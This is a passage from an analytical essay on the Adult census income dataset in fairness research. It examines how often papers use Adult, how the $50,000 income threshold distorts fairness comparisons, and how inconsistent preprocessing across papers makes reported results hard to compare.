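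Some authors change Adult when it does not fit their research question. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) needs a numerical target, and Adult's income label is no longer numerical, so it follows an earlier paper and predicts people's ages instead. Grazioso and colleagues study labels with more than two values. They found few real datasets of that kind, and they distrust purely artificial data because its makers can tailor it to support a thesis, so they split Adult's low earners into two classes by education and kept the high earners as a third. The rows are still real, but the researchers designed the outcome for their own experiment, so readers can be less sure that nobody made up the data to suit the method.

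Grazioso and colleagues also graded their version of Adult with FanFAIR, a tool for assessing datasets. Users judge some properties themselves, including the quality of the data source and compliance with legal and ethical requirements. The researchers answered "True" to these "as a result of its popularity and consensus", and Adult scored 100% for quality.

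## How Adult's use was counted and what the counts show

Several research teams have counted how often fairness papers use Adult, and their results range from about a fifth of papers to nearly all the methods in one survey. The counts are compatible because each team collected a different set of papers and they did not all use the same denominator.

### Four counts and their methods

Ding and colleagues reported in 2021 that more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness appeared to have used Adult, based on bibliographic information on Google Scholar. They give no search terms and do not explain how they separated papers that ran experiments on the dataset from papers that only cited it. They also give no total for fairness papers as a whole, so their figure shows that many papers used Adult but not what share of the field they made up.

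Fabris and colleagues collected the articles published between 2014 and June 2021 at seven conferences, two on the ethics and fairness of computing and five on machine learning, data mining or computer vision. They added articles from a set of specialist workshops. They kept articles whose titles contained one of seven strings, such as "fair", "bias", "discriminat" or "parit". Two of the researchers then checked the matches by hand and removed articles that used the words in another sense, such as a paper about bias in the poses of people in photographs.

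That left 558 articles. Fabris and colleagues recorded a dataset whenever an article trained or tested an algorithm on it or examined it in depth, which gave them 226 datasets. Adult appeared in 118 articles, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit in 35. Only nine datasets appeared in ten or more articles, and over 100 appeared in just one.

Hort and colleagues covered a narrower topic but searched more widely. They included only papers on fairness interventions for classifiers that use tabular data, but took them from any venue, including preprint servers. They started with 100 papers from four earlier surveys. Searches of six online repositories in October 2021 and July 2022 added 131, following up references added 78, and researchers whose papers were already in the collection suggested another 32. Of the resulting 341 publications, 324 contain experiments, and 249 of those use Adult.

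Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) made the fourth count in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*. They took the literature that Fabris and colleagues had screened and kept the 142 articles on fair classification with tabular data, which together used 36 datasets. They counted pairs of one dataset and one article, so an article that tests a method on both Adult and COMPAS contributes two pairs. Of the 280 pairs, 84 (30%) involve Adult.

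The last three counts are easier to compare in the same unit. Each article can form only one pair with Adult, so the 84 pairs come from 84 of the 142 articles, or 59%.

| Count | Papers | Using Adult | Using COMPAS | Using German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabris and colleagues | 558 | 118 (21%) | 81 (15%) | 35 (6%) |
| Simson and colleagues | 142 | 84 (59%) | 69 (49%) | 26 (18%) |
| Hort and colleagues | 324 | 249 (77%) | 166 (51%) | 97 (30%) |

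### Why the shares differ

The jump from 21% to 59% comes mostly from restricting the count to tabular classification, which removes papers that had little reason to use Adult. The 558 articles include work on face recognition, text and ranking search results, and presumably some theoretical papers with no data. Adult was an obvious candidate for the articles that remain.

The restriction also removes some papers that used Adult, lowering their number from 118 to 84. Some of the missing papers were probably about clustering, which groups similar people without using a label. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) lists several papers on fair clustering among those that use Adult. Most of the criticism of Adult concerns its income label, which may not matter to such papers.

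The difference between 59% and 77% is probably also due to the number of datasets each paper used. The papers in Hort and colleagues' survey use 2.7 datasets each on average, while those in the 2024 count use about two (280 divided by 142), and a paper that tests on more datasets is more likely to include any given one. Adult's share of all dataset uses is similar in the two collections. Multiplying the survey's 324 papers by 2.7 gives about 875 uses, and Adult's 249 are 28% of them, compared with the 30% that Simson and colleagues found.

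The right denominator depends on the question. The 21% figure measures how much of fairness research involves Adult at all. Hort and colleagues' 77% is the best estimate of how likely it is that a published intervention was tested on Adult by its inventors, which a bank choosing among interventions might want to know. The 30% figure is the right one for the approximate share of experimental evidence that comes from Adult, because it also counts the other datasets in the same papers.

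The 30% figure may make the problem look smaller than it is, because most papers use few datasets. The most common number in Hort and colleagues' survey is two, and 90% of the papers use four or fewer. Adult is also often paired with COMPAS. Of the 324 papers, 249 use Adult and 166 use COMPAS, so at least 91 use both. Several papers that each use two datasets may therefore all be using the same two.

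The way researchers find papers can push the share higher still. Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023), in *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems*, examined 33 interventions and found that the inventors of 32 (97%) had tested them on Adult. They drew their papers from the lists in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*. Those lists came from a search for papers that used known fairness datasets, filtered by citations and venue, so a paper that tested its method only on a hospital's private records was unlikely to be included.

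The choice of unit also affects this count, because the 33 interventions come from only 25 papers. One paper by Kamiran and Calders supplies four of them, including massaging, and used Adult for all four, so its choice of dataset counts four times. The 97% describes the best-known methods, not fairness research in general.

All of these counts treat Adult as a single dataset, although papers prepare the data differently and many do not document how. They also give a paper that relies entirely on Adult the same weight as one that uses it for a minor check in an appendix.

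Adult's popularity may also have influenced which kinds of discrimination researchers study. Simson and colleagues compared the 36 datasets in their collection with anti-discrimination law and human rights documents from several continents. Many of those documents prohibit discrimination based on property or wealth, but fairness experiments rarely test for it. The researchers attribute this partly to the fact that wealth is often what the model predicts, as in Adult. It is hard to test whether a classifier treats poor people fairly when its task is to identify people with high incomes. Religion is even harder to study with these datasets, because none of them records it.

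### Whether use fell after 2021

The four counts mostly describe the field before anyone had proposed retiring Adult. Hort and colleagues ran their second search in July 2022, after the proposal, but most of the papers they surveyed predate it. Only three of the 324 papers used data from the American Community Survey, the source of Ding and colleagues' replacement tasks, but this is weak evidence of how researchers received those tasks.

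Hort and colleagues described the criticism in their survey but still concluded that researchers who want a simple comparison with existing work should consider at least Adult and COMPAS. They also recommended using three or more datasets and choosing a diverse range. A newcomer who followed all of this advice would still start with Adult and so add to its count in the next survey.

The best evidence on what happened next comes from a small check in an appendix to *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*. Simson and colleagues took the 2023 articles from FAccT, the main conference on fairness in computing, and ICML, one of the largest in machine learning. They selected those with "fair" in the title, kept the ones with quantitative work on fairness between groups, and counted how often each dataset was used. Folktables, the package that builds the replacement tasks, was already the second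 most used.

| Dataset | 2014 to June 2021 | FAccT and ICML 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84 (30.0%) | 13 (20.3%) |
| Folktables | not yet released | 10 (15.6%) |
| COMPAS | 69 (24.6%) | 8 (12.5%) |
| Communities and Crime | 12 (4.3%) | 5 (7.8%) |
| German Credit | 26 (9.3%) | 4 (6.2%) |

The percentages are shares of all dataset uses in each period. Simson and colleagues concluded that Folktables was supplementing Adult rather than replacing it. Folktables' quick rise seems real, since its ten uses within about two years are more than any other dataset except Adult had in that sample. Adult's fall from 30% to 20% is much less certain.

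The sample is small. If Adult's 13 uses are 20.3% of the total, the total is about 64. Six more uses of Adult in place of other datasets would have brought its share back to about 30%. If we treat the 64 uses as a random sample, the count is compatible with a true share between about 12% and 32%.

The two periods are also not quite comparable. The earlier figures cover only classification with tabular data, while the 2023 check accepted any task and any type of data, so image and text datasets could have lowered Adult's share. The nine datasets that appear at least twice in 2023 are all tabular and account for 51 of the 64 uses. Even if all the remaining uses involved images or text, Adult's 13 uses would be 25% of the tabular total. The difference in data types can therefore explain at most about half of the fall in Adult's share.

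Much of the rest could be dilution. Shares of uses add up to 100%, so a popular new dataset lowers the share of every old one, even if nobody stops using the old ones. Without Folktables, Adult would have 13 of 54 uses, or 24%. If the 13 uncertain uses were all images or text and are excluded too, Adult would have 13 of 41, or 32%, which is no lower than before. COMPAS and German Credit also lost share, and COMPAS lost proportionally more than Adult did. If researchers had been responding mainly to the call to retire Adult, its share would probably have fallen the most. This is weak evidence because there were only eight uses of COMPAS, but it doesn't suggest that the call had much effect on Adult in particular.

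The published table isn't enough to work out what share of the 2023 papers used Adult, because the appendix doesn't give the number of papers behind its 64 dataset uses. If those papers used two datasets each, like the older ones, there were about 32 of them and 41% used Adult, a large drop from 59%. If they used three each, perhaps because researchers had added Folktables to their usual two, there were about 21 papers and 61% used Adult, almost the same share as before.

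### Counts within two subfields

Two more recent surveys cover particular branches of fairness research. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (Salazar, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods for training one model on data that stays with many separate holders, such as hospitals or phones. A Google Scholar search for titles containing "federated" and a word such as "fair", "bias" or "equal" found 231 works, of which 48 dealt specifically with fairness between groups. The survey now covers work up to March 2025.

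According to the survey's text, 33 of the 48 works used Adult. Its table gives 67%, or 32 works, but the list behind that figure includes one work twice, so the true number could be 31. All three counts are about two thirds of the works, far more than the 25% that used COMPAS. This is a high share for a collection that also includes image datasets.

Salazar and colleagues do not break the figures down by year, so it is unclear whether use rose or fell. But the oldest of the 48 works dates from 2020, and most probably appeared after Ding and colleagues published their criticism. A young subfield therefore seems to have adopted Adult as its standard dataset when the case against it was already public. Salazar and colleagues call Adult overused and recommend the newer census tasks.

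Only five of the 48 federated learning works used the new tasks. Four used the employment task and three used the income task, with two using both. Federated learning should have been one of the easiest fields for these tasks to catch on in, because its researchers need data spread across many holders. Folktables can supply a separate dataset for each US state, whereas anyone who uses Adult has to divide the rows artificially. Judging by the survey's table, two of the five works also used Adult and three did not. Some researchers do therefore replace Adult, but three papers are too few to say how common this is.

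The other survey, *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025), covers software engineering, where researchers often treat unfairness as a defect that developers should test for. Nepomuceno and Petrillo searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for computer science papers with both "software" and "fairness" in the title, abstract or keywords. They ran the search in August 2024 and updated it in September 2025. It returned 1,722 papers, and they kept 95 after excluding surveys, papers under eight pages and work that dealt with fairness only superficially.

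Adult appears in 48 of the 95 studies, or 51%, followed by German Credit with 37 and COMPAS with 30. Adult's share would be higher among studies that ran experiments on datasets, because the collection also includes work on planning and design that may not have needed data. The table lists datasets used in as few as five studies, but neither Folktables nor any other dataset from the American Community Survey is on it.

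Nepomuceno and Petrillo suggest that the ranking may reflect an interest in financial and socioeconomic problems. The datasets' inclusion in software packages seems at least as good an explanation. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes that five datasets come with the AIF360 toolkit: Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, a bank marketing dataset and a survey of medical spending. All five are among the top six in the software engineering count. The medical survey is the strongest evidence for this explanation, since 18% of these studies use it, compared with 4% of the papers in Hort and colleagues' survey. A habit of using whatever datasets the toolkit offers would explain that difference, whereas an interest in finance would not.

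### The missing count for 2024 to 2026

There seems to be no count of Adult's use across all fairness research for 2024 to 2026. The two subfield surveys include papers from 2024 and 2025 but combine them with earlier ones. Fabris and colleagues said in their original survey that they were working on an update with more recent articles, which would be the natural source for such a count.

Instead of a recent count, there are general statements by people who know the literature. Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, write that current studies still commonly focus on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* names the same three as the datasets researchers have used most often. The three researchers who produced the 2024 count all co-wrote *Bias Begins with Data*, so their impression deserves some weight.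 But neither paper gives a number for recent years, and the three datasets could still be the most common even if their share of use has fallen considerably.

Individual papers can't show whether Adult or Folktables is now the more typical choice, because recent examples of both are easy to find. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, from September 2026, tests its method on Folktables in place of Adult. Two months later, Grazioso and colleagues used Adult and called it arguably the most studied benchmark in machine learning. To compare how often each is used, someone would have to repeat the screening of the seven conferences with the same title words and record whether each paper used Adult, Folktables or both.

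## The $50,000 threshold and how it shapes fairness results

Every paper that predicts Adult's income label uses the $50,000 threshold, which Fabris and colleagues call high and arbitrary. Ding and colleagues' strongest technical objection to the dataset is that this threshold falls at a different point in each group's income distribution. They report that $50,000 was the 76th percentile of US individual income in 1994, but the 88th percentile for Black people and the 89th for women.

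### Accuracy that comes from the base rate

If 89% of women have incomes below $50,000, a program that predicts an income below $50,000 for every woman is right 89% of the time, but it misses every woman with a high income. The same prediction is much less accurate for men. *FairTest* (2015), which presents a tool for finding unwarranted disparities in data, reports that 70% of the men in Adult have incomes below $50,000, as do 88% of the Black people and 75% of the white people.

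Trained classifiers show the same pattern. Ding and colleagues report that logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the attributes into a probability, is 85% accurate on Adult overall, but 91.4% on Black people and 92.7% on women. Machine learning models more often do worse on disadvantaged groups. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (Besse, del Barrio and colleagues, 2020), for example, cites commercial face recognition services that were much less accurate on women with darker skin.

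Most of the reversal in Adult disappears when the baseline is a classifier that always answers "no", meaning that it never predicts an income above $50,000. The figure for men can be calculated from the other figures, since women make up a third of the rows.

| Group | Accuracy of always answering "no" | Accuracy of logistic regression | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 76% | 85% | about 37% |
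| Men | 70% | about 81% | about 37% |
| Women | 89% | 92.7% | about 34% |
| Black people | 88% | 91.4% | about 28% |

By this measure the classifier learns least about Black people, which is the familiar pattern. The raw accuracies don't show this because a group with few high earners is easy to classify correctly. Besse and colleagues trained four kinds of model on Adult, and all four were more accurate on low earners than on high earners.

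The reversal can mislead anyone who judges fairness by accuracy. A method designed to help whichever group has the lowest accuracy would concentrate on men. The classifier's 92.7% accuracy for women is also a poor measure of how well it identifies women with high incomes. If all its errors for women were missed high earners, it would have found only about a third of the women with high incomes.

### Whose income the label records

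The percentiles need a correction. Ding and colleagues describe them as percentiles for the country, but they match the shares inside Adult, after Becker's filters. In the wider population an income of $50,000 was rarer. *Total annual money earnings of persons 25 years old and over*, a table of Census Bureau figures for 1993, has 16.3% of men and 4.1% of women at $50,000 or more. That puts the line at about the 84th percentile for men and the 96th for women. (The table counts 97% of all men over 25, so it evidently includes many people without jobs.)

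The ratio between the sexes differs too. Men are four times as likely as women to be above the line in the national table and in the larger census dataset from the same survey, but less than three times as likely in Adult. For the larger dataset, *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* reports that 10.03% of males and 2.51% of females are above the line.

Becker's removal of people without work probably explains part of this, and the label may too. Adult's label, unlike the larger dataset's, is based on adjusted gross income, which interviewers never asked about. IPUMS explains that the Census Bureau estimated it with a model that simulates tax returns. According to IPUMS's entry for the survey's original field, *UH_AGI_A1*, each person's value comes from the head of the tax filing unit. A couple who filed jointly would therefore share one figure.

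The Adult data fit that reading. In the training file, 745 of the 1,568 wives (48%) are above $50,000, as are 5,918 of the 13,193 husbands (45%). Wives would be unlikely to exceed the threshold more often than husbands if the label recorded each person's own income. The file also has about eight husbands for every wife, which is odd because far more married women than that had jobs in 1993. Possibly the survey file recorded many joint returns only under the husband, so Becker's requirement of an adjusted gross income above $100 removed the wife.

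Most of the men in Adult are husbands, but only about 15% of the women are wives. An intervention that equalizes predictions between the sexes on this dataset is therefore partly equalizing them between married and unmarried people.

### Moving the line

Ding and colleagues tested how much the $50,000 threshold matters by using the dollar incomes in IPUMS Adult to relabel the same people at cut-offs from about $6,000 to $70,000. At each cut-off, they trained a gradient-boosted tree model and measured its accuracy and violations of demographic parity and equal opportunity. They then applied three fairness interventions: LFR before training, the reductions approach during training, and Hardt and colleagues' method of setting separate decision thresholds for each group after training.

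Fairness cost considerably more accuracy at cut-offs near $25,000 than near $50,000, whether the goal was demographic parity or equal opportunity.

Part of the reason is that there is little accuracy to lose at $50,000. A classifier that predicts "no" for everybody is 76% accurate, and it satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds perfectly because its positive prediction rates are all zero. The best classifiers reach about 86%, so a researcher can satisfy all three criteria perfectly on Adult without any fairness method and lose only about 10 points of accuracy. With the cut-off at the median income, the constant prediction is right only half the time, so a bad intervention can reduce accuracy far more.

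The gap between groups is also wider in the middle of the income range, as the national figures for 1993 show for men and women. To satisfy demographic parity while selecting as many people in total as are above the cut-off, even an ideal classifier with access to everyone's exact income would have to pass over some men above the cut-off and select some women below it.

| Cut-off | Men at or above it | Women at or above it | Errors the ideal classifier must make | Its true positive rate for men |
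|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 83.1% | 57.9% | 12.6% | 84% |
| $25,000 | 49.3% | 22.9% | 13.2% | 72% |
| $35,000 | 32.1% | 11.6% | 10.2% | 67% |
| $50,000 | 16.3% | 4.1% | 6.1% | 62% |
| $75,000 | 6.1% | 1.1% | 2.5% | 58% |

Parity forces more than twice as many errors at a $25,000 threshold as at $50,000. A real classifier makes other mistakes, and Adult covers a different population, so these numbers don't predict Ding and colleagues' results, though the direction is the same.

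Ding and colleagues also found that the trade-off between demographic parity and equal opportunity depends on the cut-off. When they used the reductions approach to enforce demographic parity, the violation of equal opportunity grew steadily as the cut-off rose. The ideal classifier finds every woman above each cut-off, so its true positive rate for women stays at 100% while the rate for men falls. The gap between them grows from 16 points at $10,000 to 42 points at $75,000 (last column of the table), which may explain their result.

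How much accuracy is lost by enforcing demographic parity depends on the difference between the groups' base rates, which is largest at thresholds in the middle of the range. Its conflict with equal opportunity depends on the ratio of those rates, which keeps growing as the threshold rises. A researcher using the $50,000 threshold will therefore tend to find that demographic parity reduces accuracy only slightly but conflicts badly with equal opportunity. At $25,000, the same researcher would find a larger loss of accuracy and a milder conflict.

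Even the size of the original inequality depends on how one measures it. Besse and colleagues use disparate impact, the ratio of the two groups' positive rates, for which some courts have treated 0.8 as the acceptable minimum. In the national figures, raising the threshold from $25,000 to $50,000 shrinks the difference between men's and women's rates from 26 percentage points to 12, but it also lowers the ratio from 0.46 to 0.25, which indicates greater inequality.

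Newer census data is also sensitive to such choices. *Smallset Timelines* (2022) used Folktables to build income tasks from 2015 data for California, Connecticut and Utah, with cut-offs that included each state's median. Two of the California versions had the same $36,000 cut-off but different rules for whom to include. In one, 43.8% of women were above the cut-off; in the other, 29.4% were. A group's base rate therefore depends on the inclusion rules as well as the cut-off, and Adult's donors fixed both for all later users.

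Some researchers now treat the cut-off as adjustable. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025), a study of how anonymizing data affects fairness, sets it at the median by default and then varies it, on both the reconstructed Adult and ACSIncome. Ding and colleagues kept $50,000 as the standard cut-off for ACSIncome.

### Too few high earners to compare methods

At the highest cut-offs, Ding and colleagues had so few positive cases that the confidence intervals for equal opportunity became very wide, and they could not meaningfully compare the interventions. A rough calculation gives an idea of the scale. For a true positive rate p estimated from n people whose label is positive, the 95% margin of error is about

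1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The test set had 13,755 people, of whom about 4,600 would be women if the proportions match Adult's. At the $50,000 threshold, 11% of those women, or about 500, have a positive label. If a classifier finds 60% of them, the margin of error on that rate is 4.3 percentage points. The men's rate also has a margin of error, though a smaller one, so the margin for the gap between the two rates is about 4.7 points.

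Now raise the cut-off to $75,000, just past the top of Ding and colleagues' range. In the national figures, about a quarter as many women are above that line as above $50,000. Applying the same proportion leaves about 135 women in the test set, and the margin for the gap grows to almost 9 points. A method with a measured gap of 3 points and another with a gap of 8 would be hard to tell apart. (Testing both methods on the same people makes the comparison somewhat sharper than these margins imply.)

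For smaller groups, high earners are already scarce at $50,000. Black people make up just under a tenth of Adult, so a test set of this size would contain roughly 160 Black high earners. The margin of error for their true positive rate alone would be between 7 and 8 points. Many papers on Adult report smaller differences than that between methods. Besse and colleagues complain that researchers often use fairness criteria as plain scores, without statistical control, so they derive confidence intervals for several of the criteria.

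Demographic parity is less affected, because a group's selection rate is calculated from all its members. The same experiment could therefore give a clear ranking of methods on demographic parity and a meaningless one on equal opportunity.

### A prediction without a decision

The other main objection is to the task itself, which Fabris and colleagues call contrived. They write that its social utility "appears rather limited". Someone who needs to know a person's income can usually ask for a payslip or tax return, and has little reason to guess it from marital status and country of birth.

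*Few-Shot Fairness* (2024), however, argues that income predictions are valuable for judging creditworthiness, setting insurance premiums, designing welfare programs and guiding minimum wage laws. Most of these seem like weak reasons to predict income. A lender cares whether the borrower will repay, which is a different label, and a legislature setting a minimum wage needs statistics about the population rather than a prediction of each worker's income.

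Welfare is the most plausible use on the list, but the $50,000 threshold is too high for it. Some governments that lack reliable income records estimate a household's poverty from its visible circumstances to decide who gets help. That decision concerns the bottom of the income distribution, and the threshold falls at the 76th percentile.

The lack of a real decision also makes the threshold problem harder to solve, as a comparison with tax audits shows. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) studies models that select US taxpayers for audit by predicting whether an audit would lead to a significant correction. The definition of "significant" affects who gets audited. With a cut-off of $5,000, the models focused even more on lower-income people than in the study's main results. With a cut-off of $10,000, they selected high-income people almost exclusively, but an extremely large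 share of the audits found nothing to correct.

A tax agency can argue about these options because it knows what an audit costs and can ask who bears the burden of unnecessary audits. With Adult, nobody gains or loses when a model wrongly predicts a high income, so the data provides no reason to prefer a threshold of $50,000 to one of $25,000, or equal opportunity to demographic parity.

### The reply that benchmarks test methods

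Defenders can answer that a benchmark is meant to test methods, not settle policy. Besse and colleagues take roughly this position. They accept that predicting income does not discriminate against anyone by itself, but they use Adult as a realistic example for studying credit decisions because banks assess risk with similar machine learning procedures. The reply has some force, since a program that adjusts thresholds does the same computation whether the column records income or loan repayment, and the rankings in the image recognition test carried over to new images even though the accuracies did not.

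The reply works only if the results depend mainly on the methods, and the threshold experiment undermines that assumption. Ding and colleagues kept the same people, columns and survey and changed only the income threshold, yet the amount of accuracy lost in achieving fairness also changed. When a paper reports that its method achieves demographic parity on Adult with a small loss of accuracy, the small loss is therefore partly a result of the $50,000 threshold. A bank would have no good grounds to expect the same loss on its own records.

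Claims about how fairness criteria relate to each other have the same problem. A researcher who finds on Adult that demographic parity sharply conflicts with equal opportunity has shown this only for groups with very unequal proportions of high earners.

The ranking of methods may change less with the threshold than the size of their accuracy losses does. A larger loss near $25,000 does not imply that a different intervention is best there, and the method that loses least accuracy at one cut-off might lose least at all of them. The three findings don't settle this, partly because the equal opportunity comparison breaks down at high cut-offs. They also cover only one type of model and three interventions.

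Researchers who want to keep using these people and columns can run their methods on IPUMS Adult at several income cut-offs and check whether the methods' ranking stays the same, which takes little beyond computing time. That would address the technical objection, but the prediction task would still not correspond to any real decision.

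## Why two papers using Adult may not be running the same experiment

Every copy of Adult has the same income label, but researchers decide which rows to keep, which columns to use as inputs, how to define the groups and how to train the model. These choices differ among recent papers that use Adult.

### One name, several sets of rows

Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, use all 48,842 rows. They study how to choose among trained classifiers as new cases arrive, so they train 18 classifiers on 60% of the rows and treat the rest as the new cases.

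*Where to Intervene?* reports 47,621 rows, which equals the full training file (32,561) plus the complete rows of the test file (15,060). The paper apparently drops rows with missing values from the test file but keeps them in the training file.

*Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (Naidu, 2026) compares how much privacy different groups lose when a model trains on their records. It reports 46,033 rows "after preprocessing", which is exactly the number left after removing the 2,809 people in the full dataset whose occupation is blank. The paper lists occupation among the inputs but not country of birth, which would explain why people with only their country missing stayed in.

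Soleymani, Dadsetan and Rudzicz (2025), in *SoftAdaClip*, test a training method that protects privacy. They removed incomplete and duplicate rows to reach 45,222, excluded extreme capital gains, and then drew a subsample of about 14,000 men and 14,000 women. (Removing incomplete rows alone already gives 45,222, so that count seems to leave out the other steps.)

Other researchers never use the donors' test file. *Fair Preprocessing* (2021), which measures how single preparation steps affect fairness, describes Adult as having 32,561 rows, the size of the training file. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) use a popular version with 30,162 rows. They describe it as Adult without the incomplete rows, but it also omits the entire test file. The test file accounts for 16,281 of the 18,680 omitted rows, and incomplete rows in the training file account for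 the other 2,399.

| Paper | Rows | Apparently left out | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kher and colleagues | 48,842 | Nobody | Race (white or non-white) |
| *Where to Intervene?* | 47,621 | Incomplete rows of the test file | Gender |
| Naidu | 46,033 | People with no occupation recorded | Race (white or non-white) and sex |
| Soleymani and colleagues | 45,222, then about 28,000 | Incomplete rows, then more than half of the men | Sex and age (split at the median) |
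| Cooper and colleagues | 30,162 | The test file and incomplete training rows | Sex |

Most of these differences in rows probably have little effect on the overall results. Dropping every incomplete row raises the share of high earners by less than a percentage point. Naidu trained neural networks, and Cooper and colleagues trained logistic regression on a third fewer rows, yet both found a demographic parity gap between men and women of about 18 points.

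Small differences could still reorder methods that score almost the same. The three most accurate classifiers that Kher and colleagues trained on Adult scored 87.49%, 87.47% and 87.45%. Dropping the incomplete rows could easily change that ranking.

The subsample of 28,000 is a different matter, because it seems to have changed more than the ratio of men to women. Soleymani and colleagues report an accuracy of 85.44% and an F1 score of 0.825 for an ordinary neural network without privacy protection. The F1 score measures how well a model finds the positive cases:

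F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + all errors)

An error rate of 14.56% and an F1 score of 0.825 together imply that correctly identified high earners make up about 34% of the test set. In the full Adult dataset, all high earners together make up only 24%. Women can't account for the difference, because the full dataset contains fewer than 1,800 high-earning women. If the test set resembles the rest of the subsample, more than half of the subsample's men must be high earners, compared with about 30% of men in Adult. A perfect classifier would then have a demographic parity gap of more than 40 points on this subsample, about twice the gap on the full dataset.

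### Groups and columns

Adult has five race categories, but Kher and colleagues and Naidu both reduce them to white and non-white, which combines groups with very different incomes. In the training file, 12% of Black people are high earners, compared with 27% of people in the Asian and Pacific Islander category and 26% of white people. For the merged non-white group, the figure is 15%. The initial gap is therefore about 10 points in a study that compares white and non-white people, and about 13 in one that compares white and Black people.

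The choice of protected attribute matters more. Logistic regression had a demographic parity gap of 9 points by race in Kher and colleagues' experiments and 18 points by sex in those of Cooper and colleagues. If one method reduced "the disparity on Adult" to 5 points and another to 8, a reader can't tell which did better without knowing which groups each paper compared.

Papers also differ in which inputs they give the model. Kher and colleagues drop race, the survey weight and the text version of education, which leaves 11 inputs, including sex. Naidu excludes both sex and race. *Where to Intervene?* uses 10 attributes. Excluding sex has a limited effect if the relationship column stays, since "Husband" and "Wife" reveal it. When Kher and colleagues gave the same kind of model the race column, its accuracy rose by 0.02 points and its parity gap rose from 9.5 to 9.9 points.

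These differences become a problem when a researcher copies a rival method's score from an earlier paper, or when a survey combines results from many papers as if they came from one experiment. They don't affect comparisons within a single paper, where every method gets the same rows and columns.

### What readers can reconstruct

Readers could correct for such differences if papers described them fully, but many don't. Simson and colleagues checked how well each experiment in their collection was documented in the paper, its appendices and its code. Of the 262 experiments that predict something, half (132) did not fully document the features. 98 of those gave too little information, while for the other 34 someone familiar with the dataset could make an educated guess. The target was unclear in 41 experiments and the protected attribute in 23.

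They also searched the internet for code when a paper did not mention any. They found code for 108 of 280 uses of a dataset, or 39%. They didn't count code that implemented a new method without reproducing the paper's experiments.

These figures cover 36 datasets and papers up to 2021, so they don't measure current work on Adult. Some newer papers do better. *Where to Intervene?*, for example, has public code and data, so anyone can check how it arrived at 47,621 rows.

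A dataset's name is not enough to identify the experiment, because researchers process the same file in many ways. Among 59 papers that explained how they handled race in COMPAS, Simson and colleagues found eight different treatments. One paper kept the data as it was, 38 removed some groups and 20 merged them. In 53 of the 59, only two groups remained.

### An experiment on the Bank Marketing data

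Simson and colleagues then tested whether such choices change the conclusions, using the Bank Marketing dataset rather than Adult. Bank Marketing covers phone calls in which a Portuguese bank tried to sell term deposits, and the task is to predict whether the client subscribed.

Nine papers in their collection used this dataset. The papers differed in which of two versions of the file they used, whether they protected age, job or marital status, and how they divided age into two groups. Together they had produced seven distinct versions of the experiment. Simson and colleagues recreated all seven and did the following:

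1. They trained 13 models on each version: 12 from an automated machine learning package, plus logistic regression.
2. They measured each model's F1 score and its violation of equalized odds, averaging over ten random splits into training and test data.
3. They ranked the 13 models on each measure and calculated how well the rankings from different versions agreed. A rank correlation of 1 means an identical order, and 0 means no relationship.

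The average correlation was 0.747 for the F1 score but 0.04 for equalized odds. The model with the best F1 score would therefore be roughly the same in most versions, but knowing the fairest model in one version would be almost no help in predicting the fairest in another. In one pair of versions, the second-best model for equalized odds in the first was the second-worst in the other. Simson and colleagues repeated the exercise with algorithms designed for fairness, and those rankings were unstable too.

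The correlation of 0.04 probably reflects differences in research question as well as in data preparation. Some versions protect age and others marital status, and there is little reason to expect the model that is fairest by age to be fairest by marital status as well, even if everyone prepared the data identically. The models also differed less in equalized odds than in F1 score (an average range of 0.10 against 0.20), so noise could more easily change their ranking on equalized odds. Still, all seven versions come from published papers that name the same dataset, and a practitioner reading those papers would face this mixture.

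### Similar tests on Adult

*The Impact of Data Preparation on the Fairness of Software Systems* (2019) tested different combinations of data preparation choices on Adult and German Credit. One choice was the encoding, meaning how to turn categories such as occupation into numbers. On Adult, the best encoding and the best way of resampling the rows both depended on the fairness measure. On German Credit, one simple encoding tended to give fairer predictions whatever the measure.

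The same experiments applied the 80% rule, which requires the ratio of two groups' positive rates to be at least 0.8. No configuration met this standard on Adult, while most did on German Credit. Women in Adult are only a little over a third as likely as men to be high earners, so any accurate classifier will fall far short of 0.8. Data preparation changed which option looked best on Adult but could not remove a disparity of that size.

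Two papers using Adult may also differ in the kind of model they train. *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) tested fairness interventions that act before or after training, pairing each with five kinds of model on Adult, including logistic regression, random forests and a neural network. The results varied significantly with the model for interventions that act before training, but only slightly for those that adjust finished predictions.

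Two researchers could therefore test the same pre-processing method on the same rows of Adult, one with logistic regression and the other with a random forest, and disagree about how well it works. The Adult experiments show that choices outside the fairness method can change its apparent performance on this dataset. They measured something different from the Bank Marketing test, however, so the 0.04 is not an estimate for Adult.

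### When only the training sample differs

Even researchers who agree on the rows, columns and type of model can get different predictions, because each trains on a different random sample. Cooper and colleagues measured how much the predictions for individual people vary as a result.

They set aside some people for testing and drew 101 training sets from the remaining rows by bootstrapping, which picks rows at random and can pick the same row more than once. They trained one model on each training set and recorded every model's prediction for each person in the test set.

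Self-consistency is the probability that two of these models agree about a person. If B models make predictions, of which B0 are negative and B1 positive, then

self-consistency = 1 − 2·B0·B1 / (B(B − 1))

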